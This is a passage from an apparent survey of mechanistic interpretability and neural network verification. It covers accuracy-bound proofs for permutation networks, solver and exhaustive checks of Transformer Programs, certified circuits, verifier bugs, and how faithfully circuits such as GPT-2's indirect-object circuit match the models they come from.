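Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks from different random starting points and applied three kinds of proof to each.

| Proof | Models | Average accuracy bound | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100 | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| ρ-set explanation | 100 | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-set explanation, where it fits | 55 | 91.7% | |
| Coset explanation | 100 | 0% | |

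The ρ-set bounds are mostly near 100% or at 0%, so few models have a bound close to the average of 50.4%. The bound is at least 95% for 45 models. The 55 models that fit the explanation have an average bound of 91.7% and account for essentially all of the overall average, since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%.

The other 45 models depart from the explanation in one of two ways. In some, different neurons effectively use different heights, which breaks the symmetry. These models tend to have larger weights and a higher loss, the quantity that training minimises. In others, some of the required pairs of points have no neuron. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum, much as the modular addition networks approximate an integral.

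The team noticed these departures while investigating models with poor bounds, so the split into groups of 55 and 45 wasn't independent of the results. Even so, the departures are visible in the weights. Measuring accuracy by brute force doesn't reveal them, because the networks in both groups answer almost perfectly.

How often the explanation fits also depends on the task. In the same kind of experiment, it failed to fit 48% of models trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the alternating group $A_5$, which contains half the permutations of five objects.

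The good bounds also do not extend to the models' confidence. Wu and colleagues tried two ways of turning their accuracy proofs into bounds on the loss, which depends on the probability a model gives to the right answer. Neither produced a meaningful result.

### Why a vacuous bound is weak evidence

The coset verifier gives an accuracy bound of 0% for every model, even though the neurons behave roughly as the coset explanation describes. The explanation specifies when a neuron is silent but not how active it is otherwise, so the proof has to assume the worst case. The idealised margins are above zero, but the real models could differ from the idealisation by much more than those margins. The explanation also omits the table $w$, so the team trained further networks without one, and the bounds were still vacuous.

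Wu and colleagues conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, while a vacuous one is only weak evidence against it. Turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and their coset proof may have used harsher assumptions than necessary. Errors that compound through a network can also make the bound vacuous even when the explanation is right.

They argue that causal interventions have the opposite strengths. An intervention with the wrong effect can refute an explanation, but one with the expected effect may fit several explanations equally well. To test this, they took interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support the coset explanation and repeated them on networks that add modulo 53, where exact cosets of the required kind don't exist because 53 is prime.

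| Intervention | Accuracy, permutations of five | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the tables for $x$ and $y$ | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one table | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both tables | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The pattern is the same in both columns, so these results can't show that the permutation networks use cosets. For example, swapping the tables would break any network that had learned different tables for its two inputs.

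A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), argues that networks trained on modular addition use approximate cosets. If so, the modulo-53 networks may share part of the mechanism, and the test excludes only an exact version of it. The paper also treats coset circuits in permutation networks as established, so a bound of 0% didn't lead other researchers to abandon the coset account.

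### A perfect bound without understanding

A tight bound alone can't show understanding, because brute force proves 100% accuracy for these networks without any explanation.

As with max-of-K, the time a proof takes has to count as well as the accuracy it guarantees. The ρ-set proof takes 34% as long as brute force, and in that time brute force on part of the inputs could prove an accuracy of only about 34%. The ρ-set proof averages 50.4% over all models and 91.7% over those that fit. The explanation contributes the gain over brute force's 34%.

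The threefold saving is modest, and it excludes the work of producing the description. The team ran the automated search for each description several times and kept the result that gave the highest bound. The saving should grow with the task, because the work grows with the cube of the number of permutations for brute force but only with the square for the verifier.

*Evaluating Explanations* reaches a similar answer through the philosophy of science. It proposes virtues that make an explanation more likely to be true, and applies them to what it calls the straightforward explanation, a record of every calculation the network performs on an input. This record is accurate, precise and falsifiable. But it isn't simple, because it compresses nothing, or unifying, because it treats each input separately. It also makes no new predictions, and slightly changing one weight would usually not affect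 how well it performs. The framework ranks simplicity, new predictions and resistance to such arbitrary changes as the most important virtues, so the record is a valid but poor explanation.

The framework's favourable assessment of compact proofs isn't independent, because Louis Jaburi co-wrote both the framework and the permutation study. This shared authorship doesn't affect whether the argument about brute force is sound.

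Accuracy bounds don't capture all the evidence for an explanation. Two of the representations available to the permutation networks use four-by-four matrices, yet Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one far more often than the other. This difference can be explained by the ρ-set account, under which the common representation needs at least five points and 25 neurons, while the rare one needs at least ten points and 100 neurons. Under the framework, further consequences of this kind count in an explanation's favour, and this one would do so even if every accuracy bound were vacuous.

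### Which parts of an explanation a bound supports

A bound supports only the claims that the proof uses. Because the cubic max-of-4 proof looks up every attention score, its 95.3% accuracy bound is evidence that the head favours the maximum strongly enough, but not that the scores rise steadily with token size.

Comparing proofs that take similar amounts of computation helps isolate what an explanation adds. The coset and ρ-set verifiers have the same order of complexity and run on the same kind of network, yet one always gives an accuracy bound of 0% and the other often gives nearly 100%. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* interprets this as a more detailed explanation giving a tighter bound for the same proof length.

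The ρ-set verifier's distance formula also includes $\|a-\tilde a\|$, the difference in hidden activity, so an idealised model that reached the same answers through very different neurons would get a poor bound. But even a perfect bound does not identify a single idealised model, because any whose distance stays below its margin would pass.

A researcher can also certify the match between a model and its explanation directly, without proving anything about accuracy. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for the interpretable networks that researchers use as stand-ins for parts of language models. One kind, the transcoder, imitates an MLP using a small number of active features that people can label. For a set $\mathcal H$ of internal activations around a sentence, they seek the smallest $\delta$ for which they can prove

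$$\max_j\big|\mathrm{MLP}(H)_j-\mathrm{TC}(H)_j\big|\le\delta\quad\text{for every }H\in\mathcal H$$

where TC is the transcoder. For sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity from such features, they bound the reconstruction error in the same way.

On GPT-2, the proved error for these stand-ins generally grew in later layers. Deliberate searches for bad inputs also found larger errors there, so at least part of the growth is real. Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier's error estimate in the objective reduced its proved error by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that they would stay in the top 20 throughout the set.

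With a small $\delta$, the stand-in would closely match the model's behavior on those inputs, even where the model is unreliable. For example, GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of sentences when one word was replaced with a synonym, and a faithful stand-in would have to reproduce those changes.

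## Checking a finite domain exhaustively or with a solver

On a small enough domain, a researcher can settle a claim about every input without understanding the mechanism. They can test every input, as the brute-force proof for max-of-4 does, or use a constraint solver to search for a counterexample, given the program and the claim. The solver's result depends on more assumptions than the exhaustive test.

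### Running every input or solving for a wrong answer

An exhaustive check has a predictable cost, and its result applies to the program as it actually ran.

A solver treats the input as an unknown. Suppose a program reports how often a symbol occurs in a sequence of seven, but never answers more than six. If $c$ is the true count, the program's answer is $\min(c,6)$, and a counterexample has to satisfy

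$$\min(c,6)\neq c,\qquad 1\le c\le 7$$

The only solution is $c=7$, so every counterexample consists of seven copies of one symbol. The solver doesn't have to run any of the 279,936 possible sequences of seven symbols drawn from a set of six.

Solvers that combine logic with arithmetic in this way are called SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers. They return one of three results. "Sat" means that some input meets all the constraints, and the solver provides one, which here is a counterexample. "Unsat" means that no such input exists. "Unknown", like a timeout, doesn't show whether one exists.

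Some searches can find counterexamples but can't rule them out. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) built simple state machines to imitate recurrent networks. The method checked each suspected disagreement by running the string through the network, so every counterexample it returned was real. It found strings misclassified by networks that had scored 100% on both training and test data. But when the search found no more counterexamples, the network and the state machine could still differ on some string.

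### What "no counterexample" depends on

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the program on it. An unsat result has no such simple test, and it applies to the program only if the solver's constraints describe that program correctly. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that a verifier for neural networks works on a translated network $f^*$ instead of the original $f$. It proves

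$$\text{for all } x,\quad P(x)\Rightarrow Q(f^*(x))$$

where $P$ describes the permitted inputs and $Q$ the required outputs. The translation often uses exact real numbers where the running network uses rounded ones.

The property a solver checks also has to match the task. In *frequency ranking*, a program lists the symbols in a sequence from most to least common, with ties in order of first appearance. The right answer for [0, 1, 1, 2] is [1, 0, 2]. *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) describes an older version of the solver's property that requires every symbol to appear and the counts never to increase, but ignores the order of ties. The wrong answer [1, 2, 0] satisfies this property, so a solver could report unsat for a program that breaks ties incorrectly.

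Finally, the solver itself may have bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) is a test set of 26 networks with 206 known counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. It exposed bugs in three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, the tool behind the proofs about regions around images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such failure and 3,164 correct results. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false claim that no counterexample exists can go unnoticed unless another tool finds one.

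Numerical tolerances can make two opposite answers look correct. Suppose a property holds for every input up to 1 and first fails at 1.00005. A verifier that proves the property up to 1 is right, but a judge who allows inputs to overshoot by 0.0001 would also accept 1.00005 as a counterexample. The 2026 competition therefore required counterexamples to lie exactly within the stated input domain. In the longer term, the organisers aim to make solvers supply a checkable proof with every unsat result.

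### A counting program that could not answer seven

Lee and colleagues studied Transformer Programs. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduced these as transformers designed to convert directly into Python code after training. Each piece of information in the network has its own named variable. An attention head either copies a value from one position or counts the positions that match a rule, and each MLP acts as a lookup table. Early in training, a component can mix several options, but training gradually sharpens the mixture until only one remains.

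In the counting task, the program must replace each symbol with the number of times it occurs, so [1, 5, 1, 2] becomes [2, 1, 2, 1]. Lee and colleagues used sequences of one to seven symbols from a set of six. One of their programs got every sequence in its test sample right, but given seven copies of the symbol 4, it output 6 at every position instead of 7.

In the code, an attention head marks every position that contains a 4 and adds up the marks, which correctly gives seven. The last step then chooses the answer from a fixed list of labels from one to six, so it cannot output seven. The list came from the training examples, none of which had the answer seven. Such examples are rare, since seven randomly chosen symbols are all the same only once in 46,656 draws on average.

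The team then took a second model, with the same architecture but a different random seed, and ran it on the whole domain:

$$6+6^2+6^3+6^4+6^5+6^6+6^7=335{,}922$$

It failed on 42 inputs. Six were the sequences of seven identical symbols, and the other 36 were among the inputs in which the most common symbol appears exactly six times. The missing label can't explain those 36 failures, because six was already on the list.

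This model is right on 99.99% of the domain, but a test of 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random would miss all 42 failures about 78% of the time.

### Retraining and checking again

Lee and colleagues retrained the model with many more high counts. They built 45% of the examples so that one symbol filled at least half the positions, and in most of these it filled every position. This also added seven as a label. They trained five models from different seeds, and all five answered all 335,922 inputs correctly.

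That result establishes what the models answer but not how they compute those answers. Lee and colleagues traced how one retrained model computes its scores for six and seven at the first position when the input is seven copies of 4.

| Contribution to the score | Answer six | Answer seven |
|---|---|---|
| The count, 7 | 8.8 | −7.0 |
| The sum of the counts at all seven positions, 49 | 102.8 | 192.6 |
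| Everything else | −57.2 | −117.8 |
| Total | 54.4 | 67.8 |

The count alone favours six, and the model answers seven only because of the sum. So "It counts the copies and reports the number" correctly describes the model's answers on this domain but only partly describes its procedure.

The check also doesn't cover sequences of eight symbols. There are 1,679,616 of them, five times as many as in the checked domain. The model in the table has labels only for one to seven, so it cannot give the right answer for eight copies of a symbol.

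Sorting was much harder to repair. The domain contained all 19,530 sequences of one to six symbols from a set of five, and ordinary training produced five models with 4 to 20 failures each. Adding many high-count examples fixed all the sequences of six identical symbols but raised the average number of failures from 11 to 48. After about 30 retraining runs with different mixtures, one model passed on every input. Picking the best of many runs would make a score on a sample less trustworthy, but it doesn't weaken an exhaustive result, because every input has been tested. The result still gives little reason to expect the next model trained the same way to pass.

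The result of a check also depends on which version of a model the researchers test. In an addition task, one partly trained model, whose components could still mix options, got the complete answer right 90.5% of the time. The Python program extracted from the same checkpoint got only 14.2% right. Lee and colleagues obtained the five perfect counting results by testing the networks directly, not the Python code, after every component had settled on one option.

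### When the solver is slower than enumeration

Lee and colleagues used the SMT solver Z3 to search for counterexamples, one sequence length at a time. They ran the Python program on each candidate to confirm that the program's answer was wrong. If the answer was right, they excluded that candidate and searched again, up to 20 times.

The solver was slow on a harder task, *double histogram*, in which the program has to report how many different symbols occur equally often. It took about 100 minutes on sequences of six symbols, of which there are only 46,656, and found no counterexample. For seven symbols it hadn't finished after eight hours, so the team ran the program on all 279,936 sequences and found no errors. The training data included sequences of eight symbols, so the checked domain is still smaller than the one the model was trained on.

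A solver has a clearer advantage when a claim involves continuous quantities.

### Four properties of a circuit

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) checks circuits inside language models in a similar way. In the main task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. Only the logits for those two marks count. A short reference program gives the right choice for each prompt in a fixed list $D$, and Somani defines four properties that a circuit can have on that list.

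| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Functional equivalence | The circuit makes the same choice as the reference program on every prompt in $D$ |
| Invariance | Prompts in $D$ that differ only in ways that are irrelevant to the task get the same choice |
| Edge necessity | For each connection in the circuit, setting its contribution to zero changes the choice on at least one prompt in $D$ |
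| Robustness | Changing every number in the final internal vector by up to $\varepsilon$ never changes the choice, for any prompt in $D$ |

Invariance follows from functional equivalence if the reference program ignores the irrelevant differences. Edge necessity doesn't mean the circuit is the smallest possible, since a different circuit might have fewer connections. None of the four properties is about how the circuit compares with the model it came from.

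### The certified radius

Robustness covers infinitely many vectors, but a formula can settle it when only a linear step separates the final vector $r$ from the logits. If $u_t$ is the list of weights for token $t$ and $b_t$ is a constant, the logit for $t$ is $u_t\cdot r+b_t$. Suppose the circuit chooses $y$, which leads a competitor $t$ by a margin $m_t$. Changing every entry of $r$ by at most $\varepsilon$ can reduce that margin by at most

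$$\varepsilon\sum_i |u_{y,i}-u_{t,i}|$$

where $i$ runs over the entries of the two lists of weights. Dividing the margin by this sum gives the $\varepsilon$ at which the competitor could catch up. The smallest such value among all competitors is the certified radius, and the choice is safe for every $\varepsilon$ below it:

$$\rho=\min_{t}\;\frac{m_t}{\sum_i |u_{y,i}-u_{t,i}|}$$

For example, let the final vector be $(0.5,\,0.1,\,0.2)$, with weights $(2,0,1)$ for the single mark, $(1,1,-1)$ for the double mark and no constants. The logits are 1.2 and 0.4, so the single mark leads by 0.8. The weights differ by $(1,-1,2)$, whose absolute values sum to 4, so the radius is $0.8/4=0.2$.

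The worst change of size 0.1 turns the vector into $(0.4,\,0.2,\,0.1)$. The logits become 0.9 and 0.5, so the single mark still has the higher logit. A change of 0.2 in the same directions gives $(0.3,\,0.3,\,0)$, where both logits are 0.6.

With more than two candidates, the token with the second-highest logit doesn't always set the radius. Suppose a third token's logit were 0.3 below the winner's, and its weights differed from the winner's by a total of 1. Its ratio would be 0.3, so the double mark would still set the radius at 0.2, even though its logit is lower than the third token's.

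### Circuits that were almost exact

Somani first looked for circuits in a trained model about the size of GPT-2 small, after altering its architecture to make the model easier to verify. The model's attention function, like entmax, can set weights to exactly zero, and its activation function consists of two straight lines. Somani had also removed all 25 layer normalisations by further training, which raised the model's loss on web text by only 0.0087.

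The tasks included closing quotations and choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket. In each round, Somani selected circuits using one set of prompts, tested them on new prompts, and then added the used prompts to the next round's selection set.

| Prompts used for selection | New prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
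| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The last quote circuit had 17 connections and failed on one prompt. The last bracket circuit made no errors, but it had 340 connections and contained all 144 of the model's attention heads. A circuit that large leaves out too little of the model to show where the behaviour comes from.

Both tasks require the model to find the opening symbol and choose the matching closing one, so task difficulty probably doesn't explain the difference. Somani attributes it to how this model spreads the two behaviours across its parts.

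### Rebuilding the quote circuit

After these searches, Somani rebuilt part of the same model so that it contained a small quote circuit that a verifier could handle:

1. Replace the learned attention patterns of two heads with short programs that choose positions using the tokens and their order.
2. Freeze everything else and retrain only the matrices that determine what those two heads read and write.
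3. Search for the circuit again.

One of the two program heads was unnecessary. The remaining circuit has three connections: from the embedding to the first MLP, from that MLP to the other program head, and from that head to the logits.

Somani verified all four properties on 1,280 fixed prompts, half with each kind of quotation mark. The circuit chose correctly on every prompt. Removing any one of its connections made it choose wrongly on all 640 prompts with one kind of quotation mark. The smallest certified radius was 0.01515, so the circuit passed the robustness test at $\varepsilon=0.01$.

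The whole check took 67 seconds and required almost no work from the solver. Fixing the prompt also fixes the positions that the program head selects and the straight line that applies at each neuron, so the circuit reduces to exact arithmetic with fractions. For the discrete choices, this is essentially exhaustive checking, and Somani agrees that running the prompts would have been enough for that part. The algebra is needed for the continuous perturbations.

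The proof applies to the circuit in exact arithmetic. Somani also ran it in ordinary floating point, where the two logits differed from their exact values by at most about 0.00000001.

### The original model has another route

These results do not show how the original model closes quotations. Its heads did not contain the programs, and its own mechanism may have more than three connections. Before any retraining, setting both heads to zero left the model's choice correct on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it must have had another route that worked on 98% of them.

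The rebuilt model still contains that route because Somani froze the parts that form it. With both program heads removed, the full model again gets 1,256 prompts right. The three connections are therefore necessary for the circuit's answers when everything else is set to zero, but not for most of the full model's answers.

Somani froze the other parts because in earlier attempts, when the whole model was retrained, it learned to give the right answers even with the programs removed. With everything else frozen, retraining can't create a new route around the programs, so any bypass must have existed already.

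### Known failures inside and outside a domain

Somani also published a counterexample for the quote circuit, taken from an older set of artificial inputs of at most three tokens. It refutes the broader claim that the circuit closes every quotation correctly, but it doesn't contradict the verified claim because it is not among the 1,280 prompts.

In a separate experiment, a solver found a counterexample inside the intended domain. Somani trained a small network to imitate a quote circuit and proposed a program to explain it. The program agreed with all the examples used to fit it, but the solver refuted the explanation with an input made up of an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program chose a double quotation mark for this input, while the circuit and the network both chose a single one.

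### Domains defined by a rule and by a list

A rule defines the counting domain, so anyone can check whether an input belongs to it. For example, [4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4] belongs because it has at most seven symbols, all of them allowed. The rule also covers rare inputs that nobody thought to test. Somani's quotation domain is a list, so a user has to look up a prompt to find out whether it belongs. If the prompt differs from a listed one by one word, the theorem doesn't apply. The certified radius doesn't help, because nothing limits how far the new word could move the final vector.

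Lee and colleagues' positive result covers the full range of inputs for which they designed the counting task. Somani's perfect score, however, is not evidence about prompts outside the list of 1,280, because Somani used those same prompts to choose the programs, retrain the heads, find the final circuit and verify it.

Allowing one more symbol in the counting task adds about five times as many inputs as the domain already contains. The number of possible prompts for a language model grows much faster because the vocabulary is much larger. A list avoids this growth by leaving out almost all possible inputs.

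Checking a longer version of Somani's list, with a million prompts, would take only around 11 hours at about 0.04 seconds per prompt. Finding a small circuit that is right on all of them would be harder, since the 17-connection circuit selected on 768 prompts failed on one of the next 512.

Some proofs cover sequences of every length, but they apply to symbolic programs rather than trained networks. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) verify programs in C-RASP, a small language for computations that transformers can learn. One such program recognises balanced brackets by counting. It rejects a sequence if the closing brackets ever outnumber the opening ones, or if the totals differ at the end.

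Jiang and colleagues translate C-RASP programs into a language that powerful existing tools can check. The tools can prove, for example, that two programs accept exactly the same sequences, however long. No method can succeed for every program, because the general problem is undecidable. There is also no practical way yet to turn an ordinary trained transformer into C-RASP, so Jiang and colleagues learn their programs directly from examples. Their proofs therefore don't apply to any particular set of trained weights.

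## Language-model circuits tested on sets of prompts

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has more than $10^{70}$ possible prompts of 15 tokens. Researchers who look for circuits in such a model usually narrow the domain with a template, a sentence with blanks for names, places and objects. With 100 names, 20 places, 20 objects and 15 wordings, a sentence about two people still has 59.4 million versions. A small model could run on all of them, but many tests also take replacement values from a second prompt, and there are about $3.5\times10^{15}$ pairs. The template also tends to stand in for a looser category whose members nobody can list, such as sentences in which one person gives something to another. Researchers therefore draw a sample and report an average.

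### The indirect-object circuit

The standard example is the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should output "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses 15 such templates, filled with random names, places and items. In every prompt, the giver's name appears twice and the recipient's once.

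"Interpretability in the Wild" traced indirect object identification in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads that appear to carry out three steps: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Some heads detect the repeated name, and others steer attention away from both copies of it. Heads called name movers then copy the name that still gets attention.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of every attention head outside it with averages over prompts containing three unrelated names. They computed these averages separately for each template, because the same position may hold a name in one template and a verb in another. A prompt that fits no template has no such average, so the circuit's output on it is undefined until someone chooses an average to use.

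The score is the logit for the recipient's name minus the logit for the giver's. It averaged 3.56 for the model and 3.10 for the circuit, which gives the often-quoted figure of 87%.

Because the test compares two averages, errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the model's score were 3.5 on each of two prompts and the circuit's were −1 and 8. Both averages would be 3.5, although the circuit would rank the wrong name higher on the first prompt. The score also ignores every token except the two names, so a circuit that ranked "them" above both names could still score well. Other words matter because the model gives the recipient's name an average probability of only 49%.

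A good average also doesn't show that the circuit contains everything the model uses. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the score fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A smaller circuit without the backups had an average within about 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. But when the team searched for sets of heads to disable in both the full circuit and the model, they found some that made the two averages differ by as much as 3.09.

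### Repeating the recipient's name

The three-step procedure should fail if both names occur twice, since discarding repeated names leaves no name to output. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* by inserting short sentences such as "Mary was happy" before the final clause, using 200 prompts of each kind.

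| Times the recipient is named | Model's average score | Circuit's average score | Circuit's score divided by model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit still outputs the right name with almost perfect accuracy, while the model's confidence falls. The ratio of 2.586 means the circuit outperforms the model, which is a failure of faithfulness because the circuit is supposed to match the model.

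Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the ablation. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repeats receive real information only from the second "John". The test replaces the corresponding information about the second "Mary" with an average, so the circuit suppresses only "John". In the full model, one of the heads that steer attention away from repeated names splits its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

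When the team searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the same heads, with more connections from the extra names. The list of heads therefore applies to a wider domain than the list of connections does, and the three-step procedure applies only where the recipient's name appears once.

### The worst prompts in a large sample

A circuit can also fail on prompts that fit the original template. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, 2024) looked for the largest disagreements between circuit and model rather than the average disagreement. They drew 1,000 main prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts and tested all one million pairs. In each test, the connections outside the circuit carried activity from the replacement prompt.

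They measured disagreement by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the model and the circuit give to every token and is zero when those probabilities match exactly. If the model gave one token a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave that token 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 would mean 0.015%.

The original tests of these circuits restricted which prompts could be paired. For the indirect-object task, both prompts in a pair had the same place and object. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any pairing in their main test and ran a separate test with the original restrictions. The table also includes a GPT-2 small circuit that picks a later year ("greater-than") and a circuit in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation ("docstring").

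| Circuit | Pairing | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | Restricted | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Restricted | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Restricted | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend free pairing on the ground that the proposed mechanism doesn't depend on the place or the object. That is a fair challenge to the mechanism, but it changes the ablation and therefore the claim. The restricted pairs are the fairer test of the original circuit, and it still fails badly on some of them.

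The prompts on which the circuit fails look like ordinary sentences. In the worst pair of the main test, the prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany", while the circuit's top three were "them", "the" and "Daniel", a name that occurs only in the replacement prompt. With restricted pairs, the circuit often repeated the giver's name.

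Six of the ten worst pairs in the main test involve a kiss or a necklace, although these are only two of the eight objects in the data. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The ten pairs contain only six different main prompts, so they are weak evidence by themselves. Failures are also especially large for kisses and necklaces across the whole sample, but the circuit does badly on some other combinations of object and place too. Nobody has identified the mechanism.

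In the ten pairs where the greater-than circuit diverged most from the model, both still gave the same top answer. All these maximum divergences come from random samples, so a search that optimised the prompts might find larger ones.

### Circuits extracted from different inputs

The choice of prompts affects both which circuit researchers find and how well it scores. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this with a copying task in which the words have no meaning. The prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, then unrelated tokens, then A B C, and the model has to output D. They took the tokens from one of four bands, based on how often each token occurs in the training text, or from a mixture of all four. They extracted three circuits under each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

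Circuits from the same band differ almost as much as circuits from different bands. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands share on average about 37% of their combined connections. Across the five models, the overlap was only 1 to 3 percentage points higher within a band than between bands.

Most of the differences have little effect on what the circuits can do. In the four larger models, the connections that occur under at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. The team also added the connections found under only one condition to those common to all five. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band the added connections came from and by 0.733 on the others, so these connections were hardly specialised. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialisation.

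An individual circuit can still have a limited domain. In the largest model, circuits found using rare tokens scored 92.1% on common tokens, but circuits found using common tokens scored 71.7% on rare ones. The rare-token circuits are larger and contain more of the connections that the others need. Two circuits with similar average accuracy can also disagree on individual inputs. In the four larger models, circuits from the same band as the test inputs agreed with circuits from other bands on 83–93% of examples.

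A claim about a particular list of connections should therefore name the distribution used to find the list and the distributions used to test it. A claim about the general mechanism, in which some heads find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed it, can cover all the bands, because these heads occur in nearly all the circuits.

The study varied only token frequency and, in a smaller check, sequence length. It had no positive control (a pair of inputs known to require different mechanisms), so it can't show that the method would detect real specialisation. Bayat Makou and colleagues don't claim that every structural difference is unimportant.

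### How much circuits vary between samples

Two teams could use the same template and still report different circuits because they drew different prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation on three language tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They repeated the whole circuit search on 100 bootstrap datasets, each made by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so that some prompts appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all.

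| How the data changed | Average overlap between circuits | Inputs on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 44% |
| New dataset from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

The overlap is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that are in at least one of them. If two circuits had 100 connections each, an overlap of 0.561 would mean they shared about 72.

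Part of the cause is that a connection's importance varies from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With the fast approximation that most researchers use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A search keeps only the highest-scoring connections, so a small change in a connection's average score can add it to the circuit or remove it.

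Unlike the copying circuits, these circuits varied both in structure and in how well they matched the model. The extraction method may explain the difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the method Méloux and colleagues used produced circuits with only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, at sizes where their own method reached 79–99%.

Méloux and colleagues recommend publishing the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. None of the averages in the table reaches 0.8. A stable circuit could still be wrong outside the template, since every bootstrap sample comes from the same original prompts.

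### Simplifications that fail on unfamiliar data

Researchers often explain an attention head by keeping only the strongest patterns in its activity. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether such simplifications still match the model on new kinds of input in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. They reduced one head's keys and queries to the strongest directions found in 1,000 training sequences.

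With only four directions left, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original remained nearly perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. The strongest directions seem to encode coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even, which are enough for easier sequences but not for all.

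A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. Friedman and colleagues replaced the head's softmax with a rule that gives all the attention to the highest-scoring token. The simplified model matched the original closely except when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On those inputs, the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified model was slightly more accurate.

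Similar gaps appeared in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. In one case, a model with a single simplified attention head was compared with the original on characters in names that had already occurred. The two agreed 75% of the time on Java, but only 61% of the time on the unfamiliar programming language where agreement was lowest. More deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap, so a simplification that stays accurate under one change of domain may not stay accurate under another.

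Unlike the low-rank max-of-K proofs, these experiments did not bound the effect of what the simplification discarded, so a match on familiar data did not limit the error on other data.

### Claims about a single prompt

Some circuit claims apply to only one prompt. The attribution graphs published since 2025, for example, link the features that contributed to a single output. These features belong to a replacement model trained to imitate the original, so a claim about the original also needs evidence that the two models match on that prompt.

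Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace circuits on single prompts without a replacement model. For each head that attends to a particular token, they split the head's input into contributions from earlier components. They remove the largest contributions until the attention falls below a threshold, and treat the removed contributions as the causes of that attention. They then repeat the process for the heads among those earlier components.

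Tracing a circuit for each of many indirect-object prompts shows whether one prompt's circuit is typical of the others. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fall into two groups according to whether the recipient's name comes before or after the giver's, and the wording makes little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits group mainly by wording. A circuit traced on one prompt may therefore be typical of prompts with other wordings in one model but not in another.

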